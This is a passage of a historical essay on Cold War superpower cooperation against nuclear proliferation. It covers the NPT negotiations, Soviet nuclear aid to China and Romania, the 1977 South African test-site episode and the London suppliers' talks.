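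Washington was fairly open with its allies, however. NATO governments discussed the draft of Article I from October 1966 and approved the summary of interpretations before Foster handed it over. The secrecy mostly hid Soviet acquiescence, which would have embarrassed Moscow after its years of denouncing NATO's nuclear weapons.

On 24 August 1967 the two co-chairmen submitted identical drafts in Geneva. They left Article III, on safeguards, blank.

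### Disobedient allies or mutual danger?

Coe and Vaynman argue that Washington and Moscow began working together because each had dealt with "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies" (quoted in Nuti). Their 2015 abstract also attributes the collusion to the disruption that early proliferation caused within the alliances. An ally with its own bomb needs its protector less, so it is freer to disobey. France demanded an equal voice in NATO's nuclear strategy in 1958, and in 1966 it expelled NATO's headquarters and all foreign troops. China quarrelled openly with Moscow and became a rival for leadership of the communist world.

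The order of events doesn't fit this explanation well. France began withdrawing forces from NATO's command in 1959, a year before its first nuclear test, and China had broken with Moscow well before its own first test. Perhaps both governments were bolder because they expected to have a bomb soon, but in that case the superpowers were reacting to their allies' nuclear ambitions as much as to their experience with nuclear-armed allies. Washington also first responded to a nuclear-armed France by offering its allies more nuclear sharing.

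American officials did worry about losing control of their allies, though. Seaborg's argument in November 1964 and the Gilpatric Committee's warning about influence both fit Coe and Vaynman's account. The American veto over the MLF also fits, since Washington was offering a share of the weapons while trying to avoid creating another independent nuclear force like France's.

Nuti thinks the superpowers' relationship mattered more. As long as the Soviet Union could not strike American territory effectively, the United States could give its allies missiles at fairly low risk. Once American cities were vulnerable, a missile fired by an ally in a European crisis might lead to their destruction. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 made that danger vivid. Both governments then wanted to stabilize Europe, and keeping nuclear weapons from divided Germany was central to that. Nuti therefore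 sees nonproliferation partly as a product of the change in superpower relations, not as the cause.

His term "strategic parity" is a little misleading for the early 1960s, when the United States still had far more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. His argument about vulnerability is more convincing, because a country can be vulnerable long before its enemy has as many weapons.

Nuti has the better evidence on Soviet motives. Khrushchev's condition in 1963 concerned West Germany, and Gromyko told Rusk that year that a treaty would be worthwhile even without France and China. Nuti also cites the historian Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India in 1967 and 1968. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. In his view, an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension,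 but a West German one could start a third world war. If Moscow had drawn a general lesson from China about nuclear-armed friends, it would probably have worried more about India.

The American evidence is harder to divide between the two accounts, and they overlap. A disobedient nuclear ally is most dangerous to a protector that can itself come under nuclear attack. Nuti includes distrust of nuclear-armed allies such as France among the pressures on Washington. Neither account explains very well why the deal came in 1966 rather than 1963, when both governments already had most of the same fears. The collapse of the MLF, which owed much to disagreements among the NATO allies, explains the timing better.

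### What the other countries changed

In his chapter *The Long Road to the NPT* (in Popp, Horovitz and Wenger, eds., 2017), Roland Popp argues that the treaty went from superpower collusion to a global compromise. He mostly explains a later stage than Coe and Vaynman or Nuti do. Even if the superpowers began the treaty for their own reasons, other governments could have made it worth joining, and they changed much of the text after August 1967.

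| Article | What changed after August 1967 | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| III | Rules on safeguards that let states negotiate with the IAEA as a group | West Germany, Italy and other members of Euratom |
| IV | Stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico |
| V | Access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico |
| VI | A duty to negotiate on disarmament | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
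| VII | Recognition of regional nuclear-free zones | Mexico |
| X | A decision after 25 years on whether to extend the treaty | Italy, among others |

Article III, on inspections, was the hardest to negotiate. Euratom, the nuclear agency of six Western European countries, had its own inspectors and did not want the IAEA to replace them. The Soviets suspected that NATO members would inspect themselves. In September 1967, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise, according to a later volume of the U.S. Department of State history (2018). States could conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so the Euratom countries could keep their system while the IAEA checked it. They would have about two years to reach an agreement, although Italy wanted five. The Soviets accepted revised American wording in January 1968, after being assured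 that there would be no self-inspection.

West Germany had won many concessions, and Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. Even so, West Germany did not sign until November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a 1967 American background paper from the National Security Archive, had attributed the country's hesitation to a reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms forever without some prospect of reunification.

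The other countries also had some influence over the procedure. In December 1967 the superpowers tried to stop non-nuclear states from holding a conference the following spring, before the General Assembly considered the treaty. Twenty-one countries sponsored a resolution for the conference, and the superpowers only managed to postpone it until August. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) adds that Washington only partly succeeded in preventing further Mexican amendments in the last weeks before the General Assembly voted.

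William Burr, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, finds that American and Soviet negotiators had a practical reason to give way, because they knew approval depended on the non-nuclear states. American officials feared weak support from countries such as West Germany, India and Japan if the treaty did nothing about its unequal treatment of them. Jonathan Hunt, in *The Birth of an International Community*, likewise credits Latin American leadership alongside superpower collaboration.

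The superpowers' concessions are a problem for the strong form of the theory, since they would have had less need to rewrite their draft if they could get adherence through pressure. The concessions fit the mixed form well, because it needs a majority willing to join. But they don't prove that the new articles brought countries in. Ninety-five states voted for the treaty in the General Assembly in June 1968, but they included Israel, which never joined, and South Korea and Taiwan, which later moved towards building weapons.

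The superpowers also kept control of the parts of the treaty they cared about most. Articles I and II remained as they had drafted them. The American and Soviet co-chairmen decided together which amendments to accept, and Moscow refused to submit the Mexican ones until the two sides had settled Article III. In December 1967, despite protests from India and Brazil, the co-chairmen left other delegations' papers out of the committee's report to prevent an early debate in the General Assembly.

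Brazil wanted the right to make its own nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation, and the superpowers refused because the same device would work as a bomb. India wanted changes that the Americans considered impossible to negotiate. In December 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned Rusk that persuading India might take as long as persuading the Germans had. Owen did not think India's absence would be fatal to the treaty, and Foster agreed that it should not wait for India.

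## How did the Soviet Union control nuclear technology among its allies and toward China?

By the time Rusk and Gromyko agreed in 1966 to draft Articles I and II together, the Soviet Union had already stopped helping its allies develop nuclear weapons. It had given China extensive help in the 1950s and came to regret it. It offered Eastern European countries reactors on terms that made a bomb very hard to build. In the collusion explanation, keeping these countries from getting nuclear weapons was Moscow's half of the bargain, but Moscow might well have done this anyway.

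### Helping China, then stopping

Under Stalin, the Soviet Union offered to protect other communist states with its nuclear weapons but did not share the technology. In October 1954 Mao Zedong asked Khrushchev for help with a nuclear program. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that China had better uses for the money. But he offered a small research reactor because he was still competing for the Soviet leadership and needed Mao's support, as Shen and Xia explain in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012).

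Khrushchev needed Mao again in June 1957, after defeating rivals in the Soviet leadership, and Mao backed him. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on defence technology that went much further. The Soviet Union promised China missiles, a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that an enrichment plant processes. Shen and Xia believe Khrushchev made the decision personally, to repay Mao.

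China received much of this help, including a heavy-water research reactor. Soviet specialists helped Chinese scientists obtain a small amount of plutonium, and two trains brought R-2 missiles and their equipment. The two governments made six nuclear agreements in all, covering every stage from mining uranium to exploding a test device.

Moscow still limited what it shared with China. It let its specialists lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could cover only the part he had worked on. It also withheld the technology for diffusion barriers, the porous membranes that separate uranium isotopes in the type of enrichment plant China was building.

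Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. China had not consulted Moscow, although the attack could have drawn the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China was also slow to hand over an unexploded American air-to-air missile, and when the Soviets finally received it, a crucial part of its guidance system was missing.

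Khrushchev began to stall on sending the bomb model. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, then complained that it wasn't secure enough. According to one Russian account, the model sat in sealed railcars under constant guard for about half a year because nobody gave the order to send it or unload it.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter to Beijing suspending delivery of a sample atomic bomb. The Soviets argued that their negotiations with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban might collapse if Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China one. They proposed to reconsider in two years, and added that China would not have material for a bomb before then.

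This letter is some of the best evidence that Moscow restrained an ally for the sake of an agreement with Washington, and it came seven years before the deal on Articles I and II. But the reason stated in the letter may have been an excuse. Moscow had been calling for an end to nuclear tests since 1956, and the same concern had made it reluctant to help China with missiles that year. It helped anyway in 1957, when Khrushchev needed Mao's support. By 1959 Khrushchev was secure at home and angry about Jinmen, and Shen and Xia attribute the decision to stop the aid mainly to these changes. Their account mentions no American request to stop it.

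### Why China got the bomb anyway

At first, Khrushchev meant the suspension as a warning. Only four months earlier, the Soviet Union had agreed to sell China new naval missiles, and it kept sending some military specialists. But the quarrel grew worse, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. Only nine of the thirty promised nuclear projects were complete by September. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

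China was able to test a bomb four years after the Soviet withdrawal because the Soviet Union had already supplied equipment and training, which were the hardest things to take back. Five Soviet specialists who were installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left on 8 July 1960, but Chinese engineers finished the work, and the plant produced uranium for China's first bomb. Some 260 Chinese had also received Soviet training in nuclear engineering and design. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed the program and may have strengthened Mao's determination. The Chinese named their bomb project 596 after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal.

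Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow with no leverage. In terms of Verdier's model, Soviet aid had made it permanently easier for China to build a bomb, and once Moscow cut off that aid, it could no longer threaten to do so. To control a client's nuclear program, a patron has to keep supplying something the client can't replace.

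### Reactors without a route to the bomb

Soviet nuclear aid to Eastern Europe began in January 1955, when Moscow announced that it would supply research reactors, particle accelerators and training. *Atomic Politics* (Gheorghe 2014), an archival study of the Romanian program, gives several reasons, including Soviet leaders' fear that their allies would otherwise get nuclear help from the United States under its Atoms for Peace program. Superpower competition therefore led Moscow to share more nuclear technology, the opposite of what collusion should do.

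Romania signed its agreement in April 1955 and got a research reactor, a cyclotron and nuclear fuel. A year later the communist states founded a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union put no safeguards on the facilities it exported in the 1950s, perhaps because it was too confident that it could control its allies.

Moscow began to tighten its policy in 1958 and went further after China's 1964 nuclear test. It limited new export offers to light-water reactors, required clients to buy their fuel from the Soviet Union and return it after use, and did not sell them enrichment or reprocessing plants. These terms differed sharply from its dealings with China.

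| | China, 1955–1960 | Eastern Europe under the stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactors** | A heavy-water research reactor | Light-water power reactors |
| **Enrichment** | Equipment for a plant, without some key technology | None |
| **Plutonium** | Help with extracting it | Left the country in the used fuel |
| **Bomb design** | Lectures on a design from 1951 | None |

A light-water reactor can't run on natural uranium because ordinary water absorbs too many of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Romania had uranium mines, but without an enrichment plant it could not turn its own ore into fuel for a Soviet light-water reactor. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can use natural uranium, and a country with its own mines can run one without importing enriched fuel. Many heavy-water power reactors can also change fuel while running, which makes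 it easier to remove fuel early, when its plutonium is best for weapons. The Soviet light-water reactors had to shut down to change fuel, and a shutdown is hard to hide.

Supplying the fuel gave Moscow continuing leverage, because a client that quarrelled with it would eventually have to shut its power plant. The client also could not make a bomb directly from fresh power-reactor fuel, which contained only a few percent uranium-235, although Gheorghe calls it highly enriched. Some research reactors did use highly enriched fuel, but in much smaller quantities.

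The used fuel was the bigger danger. A standard 440-megawatt Soviet power reactor produces enough plutonium each year for several bombs. Sending the used fuel back removed that plutonium from the client country, but the fuel has to cool for several years before anyone can transport it safely. During those years, the ban on reprocessing plants left the client without a plant to extract the plutonium.

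Czechoslovakia had a reactor that didn't fit this system. In 1956, before the stricter policy, Moscow agreed to help build the country's first nuclear power plant, which ran on natural uranium and used heavy water. The plant didn't produce electricity until 1972.

### Romania looks for another supplier

Romania challenged this system the most. In 1960 the Soviets turned down its request for a nuclear power plant, and in 1963 they promised one but never delivered it. Romanian leaders resented this partly because East Germany and Czechoslovakia already had agreements for such plants. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who took over the Romanian Communist Party in 1965, wanted at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power. Romania made a new request to Moscow in September of that year (Buga 2021, *Plans for Building a Nuclear Power Plant in Romania*).

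He also wanted to keep open the option of a bomb. In May 1966 Romania proposed that Warsaw Pact members take turns commanding the alliance's forces, which Gheorghe interprets as a bid for some control over Soviet nuclear weapons. The proposal would have gone further than NATO's planned Multilateral Force. In March 1967 the Romanian prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, told Soviet leaders that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it couldn't build them. "If it could, it would probably try," he said. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asked the Romanians to let him know if they ever decided to try.

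Meanwhile, Romania was trying to buy a heavy-water reactor from the West, and it encouraged British, French, West German, Swedish and Canadian suppliers to bid against one another. Gheorghe's *How to Become a Customer* describes how Romania presented itself to Western governments as an "independent maverick". This worked quite well for a while. Britain supplied a research reactor, and in November 1968 Canada offered a 300-megawatt power reactor with a loan of 65 million Canadian dollars, almost twice what Britain was ready to lend. The head of Canada's state nuclear company wondered "Are we that desperate?" because the terms were so generous.

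But the other bids failed. British engineers were behind with their design, and officials in London thought they had no chance of a sale after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The French, West German and Swedish partners had technical trouble with their heavy-water reactor, so West Germany separately offered a reactor that needed enriched fuel. Romania didn't want that reactor but kept the Germans in the competition to put pressure on Canada.

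Romania had also gone back to Moscow, and in December 1967 Brezhnev agreed to sell it a power plant if it bought Soviet fuel. Gheorghe suggests that Brezhnev may have wanted Romania's support for the NPT and a foothold in its nuclear program. Romania considered rejecting the treaty but signed it in 1968, then delayed ratification until 1970, according to the Czech article *Rumunsko a Smlouva o nešíření jaderných zbraní (1968)*. In May 1970 Romania signed a contract for a 440-megawatt Soviet light-water reactor, to be delivered in 1978, and suspended its talks with Western suppliers.

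Nobody ever built the reactor. In 1989 the plant's entire staff was a director, an accountant and a secretary. Gheorghe calls the Soviet strategy "denial by postponement". Delay let Moscow watch Romania's program and, by Gheorghe's estimate, stalled Romania's talks with Western suppliers for about four years. It also avoided an open refusal, which might have pushed Romania to pursue nuclear technology on its own, as it had pushed China.

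The outcome fits her interpretation, but the evidence of Soviet intent is mostly indirect, and Romania may have caused some of the delay itself. An October 1970 document that Gheorghe cites concerns the Romanian leadership's own decision to postpone parts of the nuclear program. Dumitrescu (2026) also treats the long negotiations as a Romanian strategy of using repeated talks and deliberately vague language to balance the Soviet offer against other options for more than two decades.

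The delay ended in 1973, when Romania resumed its talks with Western suppliers. By the end of the decade it had bought a power plant from Canada and a radiochemistry laboratory from France. In 1992, the IAEA removed a small amount of undeclared plutonium from the country. Moscow had lost control of what Romania could buy, though Romania never built a bomb.

### Sales outside the bloc

Soviet policy was also looser towards some countries that Moscow did not control. In January 1956, Moscow offered nuclear help to Yugoslavia, whose leader, Josip Broz Tito, had ordered his scientists to work on a bomb six years earlier. It also helped India and Egypt. Gheorghe reports that this infuriated the Romanians, who thought a loyal ally should come first. The Soviet Union was competing for influence in these countries and had much less need to court governments in its own bloc.

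Later sales came with more conditions. In the 1970s Moscow agreed to build a research reactor for Libya, which had ratified the NPT in 1975. It also sold heavy water to India after Canada ended nuclear cooperation over India's 1974 test. The heavy water let India run reactors on natural uranium, a kind of help Moscow was denying its own allies.

The Soviet sale to India was less of a breach of the deal between the superpowers than it looks. Moscow did replace a Western supplier that had pulled out, but it insisted on IAEA safeguards. It was also hardly undercutting an American embargo, since the United States was still supplying India with reactor fuel at the time.

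### Was any of this collusion?

Moscow had good reasons to keep nuclear weapons from its allies, whatever Washington did. Shen and Xia write that the Soviet Union was determined to be the only nuclear power in the communist bloc. An ally with its own bomb could start a war that the Soviet Union would have to join, as Khrushchev feared China might. It might also change sides or collapse. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, students demanded an end to Soviet exploitation of Hungary's uranium, and Moscow afterwards broke a promise to build the country a nuclear power plant.

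The timing also suggests that the Soviet Union had its own reasons for these controls. Moscow abandoned the Chinese bomb project in 1959 and began restricting its reactor exports around the same time, years before the superpowers agreed on the text of the NPT, so the treaty can't explain either decision. The test-ban talks may have played a part.

American behaviour towards Romania fits collusion even less well. The United States had its own reasons to please Ceaușescu, who carried messages for it to North Vietnam and later to China. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Romania and gave high-level support to a Canadian one, according to the Wilson Center's *NPIHP Partner Eliza Gheorghe Publishes in Cold War History*. It then supplied a research reactor with highly enriched uranium, which no other Warsaw Pact country got from Washington. Gheorghe (2018) sees this as part of a wider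 loosening of American export policy towards useful adversaries.

The United States was clearly willing to help a Soviet ally with nuclear technology when it wanted something in return. This doesn't prove that Washington was working against Moscow. A research reactor is a long way from a bomb, and British officials heard in December 1968 that the Soviets didn't object to Canadian sales in Eastern Europe.

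Moscow had enormous power over the governments of Eastern Europe, but several of them wanted the treaty for their own reasons, so their support is not a clear success for the strong form of the theory. Poland and East Germany feared a West German bomb, and in the autumn of 1966 they and Czechoslovakia offered to accept inspections if West Germany did the same. Romania was the main holdout. The mixed form of the theory predicts a willing majority and one holdout, but it also predicts that both superpowers will press the holdout, and in this case the Soviet Union pressed Romania while the United States was courting it.

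To show that American cooperation made a difference, historians would need Soviet records of leaders refusing an ally because they expected Washington to refuse that ally too. The 1959 letter to China comes closest, but it concerned the test-ban talks, and nobody in Moscow expected the Americans to arm Mao. Gheorghe reviewed other work on the treaty's origins in Gavin and colleagues' forum and noted the lack of an analysis of how Soviet thinking about Article IV, on peaceful nuclear technology, had developed. Without one, she wrote, readers couldn't tell how far the superpowers had coordinated.

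American records could be just as useful. It would be good evidence of collusion if Washington had refused a sale to a Soviet ally, or pressed Canada or France to refuse one, because Moscow was withholding the same technology. Romania was the obvious place for such a refusal. A joint refusal would have left Ceaușescu with only the Soviet reactor, and he might have had to accept Moscow's terms or go without.

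## What did joint US–Soviet pressure look like in practice?

Washington was courting Romania's government while Moscow was delaying the country's reactor. The two superpowers did act together over South Africa in August 1977, and declassified papers record what they did almost day by day.

Apparent cooperation between rivals can take three forms. In joint coercion, both act against the same state and coordinate their steps. In parallel pressure, each acts for its own reasons and might have done the same without the other. In abstention, one superpower applies pressure and the other stays out, perhaps because it doesn't care, so abstention is the weakest evidence of cooperation.

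### The test site in the Kalahari

South Africa had not joined the NPT, and its pilot enrichment plant was outside international safeguards. From 1975 South Africa prepared two test shafts at a military base in the Kalahari Desert. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the country's Atomic Energy Board finished its first full-scale nuclear device in 1977, before the plant had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a core. The engineers loaded the device with depleted uranium, which can't produce a nuclear explosion, for a "cold" test in August. They planned a real test for 1978.

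Moscow may have been worried for some time. Dieter Gerhardt, who spied for the Soviet Union in South Africa, recalled that Soviet officials asked Washington in 1976 to help stop the South African nuclear program. The Soviets allegedly considered a strike on the enrichment plant, but American officials reportedly rejected the idea. If this is true, it reversed the roles of 1963, when Kennedy sounded out Khrushchev about China's nuclear program. But the story seems to depend heavily on Gerhardt's memory.

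On 6 August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned Carter about a South African nuclear test site. He asked for "energetic efforts" by the United States and other governments to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The Soviets also approached Britain, France and West Germany. By 10 August American officials had drafted a reply asking for the site's coordinates, size and layout.

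The Soviets may not have found the site first. Bidgood and Potter report in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* that an American satellite photographed it on 4 July, a month before the Soviet warning, though they could not yet say when analysts had studied the pictures. The United States may therefore have had the evidence without noticing it. In any case, the diplomatic campaign began only after the warning.

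American intelligence confirmed the Soviet report within days. On 13 August the American official Philip Farley, in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), proposed demanding immediate access to the site and warning South Africa that a refusal would leave Washington no choice but to end all nuclear cooperation. He also wanted to make sure that Israel did not side with South Africa. The next day Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked the French foreign minister to join an approach to South Africa. Vance's message described the United States and France as South Africa's two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977), which meant they could threaten to cut off supplies.

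Vance intended to ask Moscow to hold off for a week on any action that might get in the way. So at this stage Washington wanted the Soviet Union to wait while Western governments applied pressure.

Washington soon asked for less. An international conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August, and American officials expected angry demands for action against South Africa. On 19 August Vance told the embassy that an inspection would be useful but warned against pushing South Africa into an intransigent position. The United States would instead take South Africa's word, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977).

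| | Farley's plan, 13 August | Vance's request, 19 August | What South Africa did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The site** | Let American and other experts inspect it | Affirm that it was not for nuclear tests | Denied that it was a test site, then abandoned it |
| **Future tests** | Promise never to test if inspectors found a test site | Promise not to test | Promised not to test |
| **Weapons** | Take no further steps towards them | Affirm that it had none and intended none | Denied any such intention, then built six |
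| **Safeguards and the NPT** | Accept both if inspectors found a test site | Accept both publicly, as the best way to calm the crisis | Joined the NPT in 1991 |

On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent its embassies a denial that closely followed the American wording, including a promise of no "nuclear explosive testing of any kind". South African officials later gave a different explanation of the site. *Memorandum From the Ambassador at Large (Smith) to Director of Central Intelligence* relays a general's claim that it was for secret, non-nuclear military work.

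### Who put pressure on whom?

Britain, France and West Germany joined the American effort. British officials coordinated with Washington and prepared parallel representations to South Africa, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a summary of Foreign Office papers. Moscow took no direct part. White House officials explained at the time that Moscow had no relations with the South African government, according to a New York Times story that also ran as NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Carter and Brezhnev exchanged several messages and then stopped.

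The Kalahari case was therefore a very uneven joint effort, in which the Soviet Union supplied a warning and Western governments applied the pressure. It is still stronger evidence of joint action than abstention, because Moscow took a risk in sharing what it knew. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, also by Potter and Bidgood, suggests that a spy in the South African navy had probably told the Soviets where to look, and American officials could reasonably have asked how they knew.

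Moscow also pressed Washington to act. After the private approach, the Soviet news agency TASS publicly accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop a bomb. Farley noted that the Soviet Union, American allies and Third World governments all seemed to expect early American action. He feared that if Washington waited, others might take the matter to the UN Security Council and the United States might lose control of it. The United States might have moved more slowly if it had found the site by itself.

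The TASS reports exploited Western embarrassment. This differed somewhat from the danger the theory describes, because Moscow was not going to rescue South Africa from American pressure by offering it arms or reactors. Moscow also showed some restraint, which Bidgood and Potter stress. When Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko discussed American nuclear help to South Africa at the United Nations in September, James Leonard, an American ambassador there, found his remarks "careful and moderate".

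### A test stopped, a program continued

After the pressure, South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and left the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Bidgood and Potter call this a success, and the timing supports them. But the test planned for August would not have produced a nuclear explosion, and South Africa withdrew its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium from the plant only in January 1978. The pressure probably had its main effect on the nuclear test planned for 1978, by leaving South Africa without a site for it.

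American officials did not expect to achieve much more. In *Information Items* (22 August 1977), Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, passed on an intelligence assessment that no foreseeable circumstances would end South Africa's weapons program. The analysts also saw no credible Western threat that could prevent a test once South African leaders had decided on one, though they thought a short delay was possible. They were right about the program, as South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and was building a seventh when its government stopped (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*).

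By the standard of Coe and Vaynman's theory, the superpowers cooperated over South Africa but failed to coerce a spoiler. South Africa looks more like one of the states in Verdier's third tier, which stay outside the treaty and suffer the consequences. The case also shows that the superpowers could agree completely about a country and still lack a threat strong enough to change its policy. Washington could cut off nuclear cooperation, but South Africa already had its own enrichment plant.

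### The London suppliers' talks

The superpowers worked together for longer on the rules for nuclear exports. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with the help of Canadian and American technology supplied for peaceful purposes. American officials were also worried about growing competition to sell reactors, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorized secret talks with the other main suppliers, according to the Wilson Center. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London as the first members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

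Kissinger feared that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed for stricter controls. His staff proposed securing Soviet support first and expected Moscow to agree to much of what Washington wanted. The War on the Rocks article recounts that Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll could not name any type of nuclear export on which Soviet policy was looser than American policy.

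That made agreement easy, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence of collusion. Moscow had already stopped selling its allies enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it gave up very little by accepting common rules, which mostly restricted its commercial rivals. Moscow also didn't join Washington in punishing India. In Maddux's collection, Nuti cites research showing that the Soviet government refrained from criticizing the Indian test.

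France was the main difficulty. It was a major supplier, and because it had not joined the NPT, it had no treaty duty to require safeguards on what it sold. If France had stayed out of the group, buyers refused by the other suppliers could have bought from France instead. The National Security Archive (2014) finds that French cooperation made the group possible, but that France also kept the guidelines to the lowest common denominator.

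According to *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines* (Springsteen, 1975), the members finished negotiating the guidelines in November 1975. They adopted a "trigger list" of equipment and materials whose export would require safeguards in the buying country. They also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not ban such sales. That June, West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil both kinds of plant along with reactors. Washington got stronger safeguards added to the deal but could not stop it.

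The next dispute was about "full fuel-cycle" safeguards, which would cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed making them a condition of supply. NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary based on British records, says that most delegations were in favour but the French were not. Canada wanted to add sanctions. The members postponed the decisions to a later meeting.

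France and West Germany were still concerned about the extent of safeguards that September, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). When the IAEA published the suppliers' guidelines in 1978, they did not require full fuel-cycle safeguards. The suppliers' group did not meet again until 1991.

The sides in these arguments did not match the Cold War blocs. Bidgood and Potter write that Washington joined forces in London more often with Moscow than with allies such as France, West Germany and Japan. This is good evidence that the superpowers cooperated actively, though mostly in writing rules. They lacked the means, or perhaps the will, to force those rules on the other sellers. West Germany, for example, went ahead with its nuclear deal with Brazil even though it depended on American protection.

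The episode also qualifies Verdier's claim that the two superpowers closed the safeguards gap through their near-monopoly on nuclear fuel. The superpowers could set strict terms for their own fuel, but France could block a common rule on everything else. As other countries learned to supply fuel and plants, the arrangement needed the consent of more sellers, as Gheorghe's market theory would predict.

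### Working together on inspections

Soviet and American officials also cooperated on IAEA safeguards, and some became friends. Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, who were on opposite sides of the NPT talks, agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections while hiking by Lake Geneva. Timerbaev later credited their "deep mutual trust" with resolving problems in the negotiations, according to the War on the Rocks article.

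The cooperation continued after the treaty entered into force. The two delegations typically worked together at IAEA meetings and NPT review conferences, and their governments regularly consulted on proliferation. Bidgood and Potter think the cooperation became more routine and extensive after the Indian test. Each side turned to the other for support so often that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion", decades before Coe and Vaynman used the phrase for their theory.

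The work on safeguards is convincing evidence that the two governments coordinated against the wishes of some other states, but weak evidence that either sacrificed anything to keep the deal. Other states bore the burden of inspections, and neither superpower had much to gain from lax inspections.

### What Coe and Vaynman counted

A few well-documented cases can't establish how the superpowers usually behaved. Coe and Vaynman's data set of superpower reactions to holdouts and cheaters is broader, and they say it supports their theory. But neither their abstract nor the reviews in Maddux's collection give the number of cases or the rules for choosing and coding them.

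The reviews show what kinds of behaviour the article documents. Nuti doubts the article's account of why collusion began but accepts that it offers "abundant evidence" of collusion. The superpowers colluded in responding to suspicious nuclear activity and in pressing other states to accept the treaty. The finding most relevant to the theory is that they also refrained from trying to "provide assistance, reassurance, or any support for" states that wanted a bomb.

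How strongly the evidence supports the collusion theory depends on what counts as collusion. In a hypothetical data set of twenty cases, the superpowers coerce the target state jointly in two and press it separately in four. In twelve, one superpower presses and the other stays out, and in the last two, one presses and the other helps the state. The theory succeeds in 90 percent of cases if collusion only requires that neither superpower help the state, but in only 30 percent if both must apply pressure.

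It also matters whether the superpower that stayed out had a chance to win over the client. Perhaps it did in only five of those twelve cases. Adding the two cases in which it did help, it could have exploited seven quarrels and held back in five, or 71 percent. That figure would be a better measure of collusion than either of the others. It would exclude South Korea, where Moscow had hardly any opening.

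Even a perfectly coded data set of this kind could not show whether the strong or mixed form of the theory is correct. It covers only holdouts and cheaters, so it can't show why most other governments joined. It could also understate the effect of pressure, because it would leave out any government that joined promptly because it expected trouble. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies, but their abstract presents this as an implication of the theory.

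Nuti also objects that each superpower treated the same country differently at different times. A single code for each country would hide this. Even a separate code for each year would show only that a superpower had changed its behaviour, not why.

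## Did the cooperation survive the hostility of the early 1980s?

Most of the joint work of the 1970s took place during détente, when relations between the superpowers were fairly good. Relations became much worse after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. American and Soviet officials still kept meeting about nonproliferation over the next few years, which suggests that their understanding on nuclear weapons did not depend on general goodwill. In 1985 their leaders publicly praised the practice. There is much less evidence that the meetings changed other countries' behavior.

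### How bad relations were

The political scientist Joseph Nye had worked on nonproliferation in the Carter administration. In his early-1980s article *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, he wrote that cooperation seemed to have diminished since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and since Ronald Reagan took office, particularly on arms control. By May 1983, many specialists thought relations had reached one of their lowest points in a generation, according to a New York Times article in the Reagan Library.

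That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union* devotes a chapter to the crisis. The next chapter covers a Soviet walkout from talks on medium-range missiles and the war scare of that winter. According to the Office of the Historian, the two governments agreed on new arms talks only in January 1985 and planned to start them in March, so for more than a year they weren't negotiating about their own nuclear weapons.

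### When the regular meetings began

According to William Potter, the two governments consulted on nonproliferation every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter 2021) describes these meetings as being at the level of assistant secretary of state or deputy foreign minister.

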